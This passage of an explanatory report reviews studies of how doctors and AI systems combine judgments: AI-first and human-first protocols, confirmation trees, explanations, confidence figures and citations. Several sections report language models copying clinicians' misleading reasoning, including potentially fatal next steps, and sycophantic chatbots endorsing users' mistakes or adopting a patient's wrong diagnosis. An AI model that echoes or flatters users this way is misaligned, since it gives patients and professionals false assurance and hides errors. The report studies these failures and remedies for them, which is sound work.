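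AI-first had a clearer advantage on what Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on these decisions, which matter most to a patient. But this was one of several secondary results, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. The researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

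When doctors answered first, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Doctors in the AI-first group gave no initial answers, so there is no matching figure for them.

When doctors went first in the trial, their answers also seem to have influenced the AI's analysis, a problem that a classifier doesn't have. The AI received those answers along with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first. When the AI had gone first, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group only 3% of the time.

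So the two groups differed in both the content and the timing of the AI's advice. Doctors who judged first got a second opinion that partly echoed their own, which could explain some of the advantage of having the AI go first. The next section explains why the AI's answer drifts towards the doctor's and how to prevent it.

An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant improvement in doctors' scores. This may mean that a structured procedure matters more than who goes first. But doctors in the second trial were also more used to chatbots, with only 8% being first-time users, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

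### Keeping the answers apart

The remaining option is to have the person and the AI answer separately, then use a rule to combine their answers. Breast screening already has a version of this without AI, called *double reading*, in which two radiologists give separate answers and a further step settles any disagreement. An AI can replace one of the radiologists.

Double reading doesn't guarantee independence, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second radiologist could see the first reader's marks, whether that reader was a person or an AI. When the first reader was an AI, the double reading was in effect an AI-first protocol.

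Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule that does keep the answers apart. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and that their errors are unrelated. The final decision is then right with probability:

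ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it.

If everyone is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128, or about 90%. The confirmation tree takes 132 human judgments per 100 cases. A majority vote among three people with the same 80% accuracy would be just as accurate but would take 232, even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the tree reaches about 93%. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 94%, the AI does better alone, because the less accurate tie-breaker overrules it too often.

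This arithmetic fails when the first person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If a blurred image misleads both, they agree on the wrong answer and nobody calls the tie-breaker. Berger and colleagues show that the tree is most useful when the AI is about as accurate as people but makes different mistakes. In six existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

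### Does the tree beat ordinary advice?

Without the tree, most hospitals would have the AI advise one person who makes the decision, rather than take a majority vote. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with this usual arrangement on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, including those from the colonoscopy study described in the previous section. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

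The reason is that tie-breakers accept correct answers from the AI more often, although the tree is worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted someone, people receiving its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Many people had evidently made the same mistakes as the AI. When the AI was right to contradict someone, people took its advice only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers agreed with it 71% of the time.

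The AI rightly contradicted the person in 21% of all cases and wrongly in 13%. Out of every 100 cases, the tree therefore got about 8 more right than advice did where the AI was right, and about 4 more wrong where the AI was wrong. It corrects under-reliance but lets more of the AI's errors through. This is a net improvement if all errors are equally serious, but not if the AI's errors are the more dangerous ones.

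The most obvious drawback is the extra labour. The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so a fairer comparison would let the advised person consult a colleague just as often. Results also depend on who breaks the ties. Pairing someone with a weak tie-breaker gave slightly worse results than showing that person the AI's advice. A strong tie-breaker improved on advice alone by 5.6 points for the best performers and 17 for the weakest. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, who would see only the disputed cases.

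The tree did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews. People were right about these only 51% of the time, so asking a second person was little better than chance.

Nobody worked with the tree in these studies, because the researchers recombined answers that people had given on their own for other experiments. In a real clinic, the first reader might take less care knowing that an AI will check every answer, and a tie-breaker will know that each case they receive has already caused a disagreement.

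### Kasparov's law and displaced AI

Cabitza's group has been simulating similar arrangements for some years. In *Studying human-AI collaboration protocols*, Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2021) combined 12 radiologists' readings of knee scans with two AI models in eight forms of double reading. They were testing "Kasparov's law", named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which holds that a weak human with a machine and a good process can beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

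*Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis* (Papale, Lopiano and colleagues, 2025) tested the law with 16 radiologists, 18 orthopaedic X-rays and a simulated AI that was right 89% of the time. A simple majority vote reached 82% accuracy. Three rules that favoured the more accurate or more confident readers reached 91% to 92%. Weaker radiologists under the better rules outscored stronger ones under the worse rules, as the law predicts.

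This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers judged which rules were better by how well they had worked in the same experiment. The best rules also beat the AI alone by only two or three points, while a single X-ray counted for more than five points of a radiologist's score. A hospital would also have to know which of its readers are more accurate before it could give them more weight.

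*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a wider comparison. It calls human-first "inhibition", because it delays the person's use of the AI, and calls protocols in which the person never sees the AI's answer "displacement". Their version of displacement follows the same steps as the confirmation tree. They simulated it with data from four specialties, and the table compares its accuracy with that of the other protocols.

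| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displaced | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

No protocol was best in every specialty. Displacement scored highest in three, although its lead over human-first on the X-rays was not significant. On the ECGs it did worse than the AI alone. Readers were right about the ECGs only 54% of the time, so a tie-breaker could add little. The formula for the confirmation tree predicts a score of 64% there, almost exactly the actual result. For endoscopy it predicts 88%, but the actual score was 85%, probably because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

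AI-first beat human-first in both specialties tested. But these are the same two experiments as in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, so they add no independent support. In the 2023 results, human-first averages about 81% on the knee cases, but in *Five Degrees of Separation* it scores 77%. That paper also lists 14 radiologists instead of 12, which may explain both this difference and the surplus of knee cases noted in the previous section.

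Cabitza and colleagues also compare how much human work each protocol takes. For 100 cases, AI-first needs 100 human judgments and human-first needs 200, because people answer each case twice. Displacement needs 100 plus one for each disagreement, or about 132 on the knee scans. Counting a quick confirmation as a full judgment overstates the work in human-first, since the veterinary radiologists took no longer with that protocol.

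### What speaks for each choice

AI-first has the best results so far among protocols in which one person sees the advice and decides. It makes most sense when the AI is known to be reliable on the kind of case being judged and people often make mistakes on their own, as the ECG novices did. The evidence for it is weaker with skilled people. The knee radiologists did about as well in either order when they saw the advice without a heat map, and the veterinary radiologists did worse with AI-first when the AI was wrong.

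Having the person judge first suits a new system, a new hospital or the weeks after a software update, when nobody yet knows what mistakes the AI will make. It also makes sense when accepting a wrong answer from the AI would be much worse than rejecting a right one. But people who have already answered rarely change their minds, so this approach needs some way of getting them to take correct advice seriously.

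Keeping people's answers separate from the AI's is attractive where a second expert is available anyway, as in breast screening. It requires people who are clearly better than chance and an AI that isn't far more accurate than they are. It also requires deciding who is responsible for the result, since a tie-breaker can overturn a colleague's diagnosis without the two discussing the patient.

Someone who chooses AI-first can still run regular human-first periods, as advised, but a few days may not be enough to measure how often people give up correct judgments. When the AI is accurate, the person is rarely the only one who starts out right, so the measurement may require pooling results across several doctors or periods.

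## Keeping the AI from copying the person

A classifier that reads knee scans receives only the scan, so the radiologist's opinion can't affect its answer. A language model receives whatever the user types, and doctors often include their own view. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that they typically worked out a diagnosis first and then asked a language model to check it, some of them for reassurance. But if the model's answer depends on the doctor's, its agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right.

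Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the AI instead simply repeats the doctor's answer, they agree on all 100 cases and are right on 80, so the doctor learns nothing from their agreement. The doctor also gets no warning about the 20 mistakes, 16 of which an independent AI would have contradicted.

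Copying only some of the doctor's answers does less damage than copying all of them, but it still does some. If the AI copies the doctor on a random half of cases and judges the rest itself, the answers they agree on are right 86% of the time, and the AI contradicts only 8 of the doctor's 20 mistakes.

A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will still treat agreement with the AI as meaning a 94% probability. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, which economists call *correlation neglect*. Two independent judgments with odds of 4 to 1 combine to give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has only the doctor's own evidence, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

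Double-counting can also lead to worse decisions, because the doctor gives whatever the AI repeats twice the weight of anything else they know. In Kong and colleagues' model, if more than half of the AI's evidence duplicates the person's and the person trusts the AI fully, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. People who give the AI too little weight are partly protected from this, but they also waste good advice.

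### Sixty-one cases, with and without the doctor's view

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of this problem, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of 8 models. Some configurations differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration listed possible diagnoses and next steps for every case, 20 times in each of three conditions.

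In one condition, the AI saw only the case. In another, it also saw an expert's reasoning, which listed the right diagnosis among several others and suggested sensible next steps. In a third, misleading condition, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the AI to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

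It did so anyway. When the AI worked alone, its list shared three or more diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs, since good lists for the same patient will overlap. After the AI saw the expert's list, the share rose to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this increase *content steering*, meaning that the AI's answer includes more of the doctor's content than it would have if the AI had worked alone. Content steering also seems to happen with real doctors' answers, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues in the previous section.

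With expert reasoning, the share of runs in which the AI listed the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With misleading reasoning, it fell by an average of 5.4 points, though the loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning lost none.

The expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so an AI that copied the whole list without reading the case would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't establish that sharing your reasoning does four times as much good as harm. Some of the gain may be real, because the AI also put the right diagnosis first more often, which copying a list doesn't guarantee. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate real improvement from copying.

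The gain also comes when the doctor has already listed the right diagnosis, so seeing it on the AI's list too helps them little. Steering made the AI worse when the doctor had missed the diagnosis, which is when they need a second opinion.

### Repeating dangerous suggestions

Clinicians rated the harm each misleading next step could cause, from mild harm to death. The table shows the share of these steps that the AI went on to suggest.

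| Possible harm | All configurations, at least once in 20 runs | All configurations, in most runs | GPT-4o, at least once | Gemini 3 Pro (high reasoning), at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% | 90% | 39% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% | 88% | 34% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| Death | 32% | 5% | 78% | 11% |

The "at least once" figures are worse than what a doctor who asks only once would see. They also include suggestions the AI might have made without seeing the misleading reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, seeing that reasoning raised the overlap with harmful steps by about half a percentage point at most, so it would probably have made most of the "echoed" suggestions anyway. For GPT-4o, the overlap rose by 34 points, so it was clearly copying.

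One of the three remedies Lopez and colleagues tried was having the AI reason for longer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when given misleading input, and with low to high reasoning it lost between 1.7 and 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent benefit. Reasoning also made GPT-5 much harder to correct. When a doctor argued for the right diagnosis after GPT-5 had chosen a wrong one, it switched 86% of the time without reasoning and 26% with it.

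Another remedy was to run the AI 20 times and keep only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs (the "in most runs" column of the table). The filter kept about 73% of the expert's helpful next steps, so it removed more bad advice than good. But the improvement over a single answer is smaller than it looks in the table, since a single answer wouldn't contain every suggestion that turns up once in 20 runs. And if the AI copies a dangerous suggestion 70% of the time, the filter will nearly always keep it.

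The simplest remedy was to tell the AI that the doctor was unsure, by adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the doctor's notes. The researchers tested three versions on three models: this statement, an instruction that described the user as inexperienced, and both together. With GPT-5, misleading reasoning had cut the share of runs with the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three versions closed the gap. Across the models, the share of moderately harmful suggestions repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, but for potentially fatal suggestions it fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%.

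Lopez and colleagues suggest that software should ask doctors to flag their uncertainty. That won't help when a doctor is confident but wrong, so it may be safer to add the warning every time. Adding it every time did not reduce the gains from expert reasoning.

Newer models still have the problem. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, compared with an average of 32.1% across all nine models tested. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to something the patient hadn't suggested, so a tester who looks only for copied answers would miss most of these changes.

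### What agreement does to people's decisions

Content steering is related to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth, but it is harder to notice. A doctor can see when the AI praises their diagnosis, but can't tell that the third item on its "independent" list came from their own notes.

Sycophancy can do damage when someone needs the AI to find a mistake. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, yet 71% of them noticed no difference. The gap in improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because in the study a separate model with access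 to the solutions identified the student's misconceptions for both chatbots.

Even accurate examples can mislead if the AI chooses them to fit the user's guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel surer of that guess, although the example fits both rules. Only 5.9% found the rule with GPT-5.1 on its default settings, compared with 29.5% when the examples were even numbers picked without regard to the guess. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would grow surer of a wrong guess if they believed the examples were independent of it.

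Other evidence is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

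These results can be reconciled. The chatbot in the decision experiment was biased but still supplied facts and counterarguments, and people may have expected some flattery and adjusted for it. In the number game, the AI's examples were the only new evidence, so people had nothing to correct them with. A doctor's request for a second opinion on a missed diagnosis is closer to the number game.

User ratings are a poor way to tell which AI is independent. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a standard model with a version told to put accuracy before agreement. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version got 82% of questions right and the standard one 60%. But people who worked with the accuracy-first version found it less satisfying and less trustworthy.

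### Getting the AI's answer first

The most reliable protection is to make copying impossible, by getting the AI's answer before it sees the person's:

1. Start a new session and give the AI the case without the person's view. Check the attached documents too, because a request form that says "suspected pneumonia" gives the view away.
2. Save the AI's answer where later conversation can't change it, along with the model version and the instructions.
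3. Record the person's initial judgment.
4. Compare the two saved answers and show the person where they differ.
5. Hold any discussion with the AI in a separate session, and log changes of mind separately from the original answers.

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow of this kind for models that are easily influenced. It doesn't require the AI-first protocol described in the previous section, because the software can generate the AI's answer first and hide it until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. This keeps both judgments independent.

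Telling the AI to think for itself is not an adequate substitute. Everett and Lopez both gave such instructions, and the AI's answers still drifted towards the doctor's. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic can backfire, making a Llama model agree more and two Claude models disagree too much. If a language model summarizes the differences in step 4, it sees both answers and may understate how much they differ, so the person should also see the originals.

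Before relying on any arrangement, a tester can measure how much a person's view steers the AI by running it on the same cases with no human view, with a right one and with a wrong one. Each case is run several times under each condition because answers vary from run to run. The larger the share of right answers the AI abandons after seeing a wrong view, the less its agreement can be trusted.

Even when their answers are saved separately, the doctor and the AI may tend to make the same mistakes. If they do, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is lower than the 94% in the opening example. The real figure has to be measured by counting how often agreed answers turn out wrong.

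The main drawback is that the AI doesn't get information that the person knows but the file doesn't contain. A patient may have told the doctor that they stopped taking their tablets on Monday, which is the kind of broken-leg fact that justified overruling Meehl's formulas. Without it, the AI may confidently answer the wrong question, and the doctor may waste time on a disagreement that one sentence would have settled.

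The person can give the AI much of this knowledge as facts, without their conclusion. The doctor adds "stopped tablets on Monday" but not "I think this is heart failure", and the AI answers again, with both answers saved. If the new fact changes the AI's answer, that is a reason to take the change seriously. But the doctor's opinion will still have some influence, because a doctor who suspects heart failure will ask about swollen ankles and may not ask about a recent flight.

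When the AI needs to know the person's view, for example to criticise their treatment plan, it helps to put that view as a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave more sycophantic replies the more certain the user sounded. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. "Could this be heart failure?" is therefore safer than "I'm convinced this is heart failure". However, the study's prompts were about debatable matters with no clear answer, so we don't yet know how well this protects the accuracy of a diagnosis.

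## Choosing what the AI shows besides its answer

Even when an AI reaches its answer independently, the person still has to decide whether to believe it. Software can show several things alongside the answer to help them decide.

| Shown with the answer | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Confidence figure, such as "85%" | Tell the person how likely the answer is to be right |
| Heat map | Show which parts of an image most affected the answer |
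| Written reason | Give an argument that the person can check |
| Source citations | Let the person compare the answer with a guideline or textbook |
| The two likeliest answers | Keep an alternative in view |
| Evidence for and against | Help the person weigh the possibilities |

Explanations may not reflect how the AI reached its answer. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the software that generates explanations often works separately from the software that generates answers. An explanation can therefore be wrong when the answer is right, or sound convincing when the answer is wrong.

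### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. Suppose an AI shows 90% confidence on 100 scans and 60% confidence on another 100. Its confidence is calibrated if it gets about 90 of the first group right and about 60 of the second. If it gets only 70 of the first group right, it is overconfident on those scans.

Suppose a radiologist is right 75% of the time on both groups of scans. She would get 150 answers right if she always followed the calibrated AI, and also if she always ignored it. If she followed it only when it showed 90%, she would get 90 + 75 = 165 right.

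Besides being calibrated, the AI's stated confidence has to be higher on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An AI that showed 75% on all 200 scans would be calibrated, since it gets 150 of them right, but the figure wouldn't help the radiologist decide when to follow it. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence failed this second requirement on the deception questions described earlier.

Raw confidence scores are often badly calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues corrected their classifier's scores by checking them against its accuracy on a separate set of cases. A hospital can do the same, but should repeat the check when its patients, its scanners or the AI change.

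People don't always make good use of the figures an AI shows. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten hard visual puzzles each, and asked them to find the missing part of a pattern. The AI was right on six of each person's ten. People who saw its probability for every possible answer got 60.5% right, the highest score of the four groups with AI support, but the differences between those groups could easily be due to chance.

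The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same responses. They took the AI's answer when its top probability was much higher than the next one, and otherwise kept the person's. This would have scored 69.5%, so the probabilities contained useful information that people had missed. The rule needs testing on new puzzles because the researchers devised it after the experiment.

### The white-box paradox

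In the *white-box paradox* mentioned earlier, an explanation leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it, because it persuades people whether the advice is right or wrong. This is a paradox because explanations are supposed to expose bad advice, since a person who sees a poor reason should doubt the answer. Cabitza's group sometimes uses the term more narrowly, for a plausible explanation that leads someone to accept wrong advice.

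Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all the earlier experiments where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. The explanations may have improved accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 online participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

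On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. Together they got 89% when people saw the AI's confidence figure and 88% when highlighted words explained its answer. Explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than the confidence figure did on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

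The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

They also tried giving reasons for the two most likely answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. The second version made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, as intended. But doubting the AI's answer doesn't help much if you can't work out the right one, and their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

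In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a related approach, "evaluative AI", in which the AI gives evidence for and against the person's own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. This would avoid favoring one answer from the start. But the person must still judge the evidence, and may never consider the right hypothesis.

### Heat maps and fluent reasons

A randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states tested whether visual explanations could protect them from a biased AI. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

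The explanations prevented at most about two points of the damage, and even that could be chance. The strong version of the white-box paradox predicts that explanations make things worse. They didn't clearly do so here, but they failed as a safeguard. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which heat maps also added little. The surgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not significant.

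Written explanations can be more persuasive. In the *Fool Me Once?* (2024) experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 medical images. Written explanations led to over-reliance, but combining them with a heat map was the most useful option. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match that of the advice, for example when correct advice came with an explanation full of errors.

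In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive reason for it. The reasons made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy.

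An explanation can also make people feel surer without making them more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

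Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose an explanation. People may like one because it makes them feel that they understand the case.

### Bad reasons for good advice

The opposite problem is that a bad explanation can lead people to reject a right answer. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", where XAI stands for explainable AI. They tested it on 22 master's students, who solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles but gave an irrelevant reason on six of those. In one, it correctly picked the odd word out of a list but said the other words were colours when they were names of flowers.

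The students did significantly worse on the puzzles where correct advice came with an irrelevant reason than on those where it came with a good one. Their confidence was not significantly lower, which suggests they hadn't noticed anything wrong. The two sets contained different puzzles, which could explain some of the gap, although the researchers found that the puzzles with irrelevant reasons were, if anything, easier.

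The experiment can't show whether good reasons make people accept wrong advice, because the chatbot's wrong answers all came with misleading reasons. Also, no group saw the advice without a reason.

Cabitza and colleagues recommend withholding explanations unless the AI is very confident. This would keep people from seeing some persuasive explanations for wrong answers, but they would still see explanations for the AI's confident mistakes, which may be the hardest to catch. Bansal and colleagues did nearly the reverse, giving people more to consider when the AI was unsure. Neither group has shown that its rule makes decisions more accurate.

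### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) respond to these disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the effort of solving the problem themselves and the risk of accepting the AI's answer without checking. If checking the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people won't do it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

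They tested this with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could catch the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace every step themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, people never accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people tried this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each right answer also reduced over-reliance, as expected if people weigh effort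 against reward.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A heat map offers no such proof, so a radiologist who sees a knee ligament highlighted still has to judge whether the ligament is torn, which is the original task. This may be why heat maps have improved accuracy so little.

Written arguments can produce results closer to those from the maze when the problem is in words. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. The table shows how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong.

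| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reason written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reason written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own reasons helped people accept its right answers and catch its wrong ones. On the visual puzzles, however, people who saw written reasons recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. Perhaps a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a picture.

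Each group had 20 people, with four wrong answers per person. On the LSAT questions, people recovered in 38 of 80 cases with the AI's reasons and 22 of 80 with none. The researchers also report identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, and one of them looks like a copying error. The result is encouraging but needs repeating, especially since expert-written arguments in Bansal's study gave no significant benefit on the same kind of question.

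### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations should also make checking easier, since a doctor can read the relevant passage instead of searching for it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, making 736 decisions in all.

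The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and marked whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They were told to judge this separately from whether they thought the answer was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But how they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

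| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice over a wrong judgment | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right judgment against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians who disagreed with CORA switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 65% if it was wrong, so they barely distinguished between the two. No source can establish a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can still come with a source about the right disease or drug, and this seems to have convinced some physicians.

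Paying attention to the citations was still sensible, although apparent support sometimes misled the physicians. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

The citations may not have caused the physicians to switch, since the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already convinced by it may have been more inclined to see the citations as supportive. The figures for resistance to wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, so the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%, and the 92% anywhere from 79% to 100%.

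The study also doesn't show how much the citations contributed to the overall gain, because nobody saw CORA's answer without them. Some of the gain could have come from physicians taking a second look at the question. This seems to have played little part, since in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA both started out wrong, the physician never ended up with the right answer.

Physicians switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times, but 61 times they kept a wrong answer when CORA's was right. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while physicians using it were right in 608. If all errors are equally serious, then despite the safety warning, ignoring CORA's right answers was a bigger problem than following its wrong ones.

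### How accuracy can rise while resistance falls

These experiments seem to conflict with the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. One difference is that Bansal's group tested whether an explanation adds anything to the AI's answer and confidence, whereas the meta-analysis compared people using an AI with people who had none. As noted earlier, the association between explanations and larger gains may also not be causal.

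Even if the explanations did cause the larger gains, they could still have made people worse at resisting wrong advice. What happens to average accuracy depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. An explanation raises accuracy if:

(cases where only the AI is right) × (rise in adoption of right advice) > (cases where only the person is right) × (fall in resistance to wrong advice)

If apparent support from a citation caused the differences in Chanda's study, it would raise adoption of right advice by 43 percentage points and lower resistance to wrong advice by 57. CORA alone was right in 171 decisions and the physician alone in 48, so having apparent support in all of these decisions, rather than in none, would gain about 73 right answers and lose about 27. Average accuracy would rise even though the physicians would be much easier to mislead.

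With a weaker AI, the same citations would reduce the number of right answers. If there were 100 cases of each kind, they would add 43 right answers but prevent 57.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable loss in their ability to override wrong advice. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment may have missed a modest loss.

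### Testing the added information

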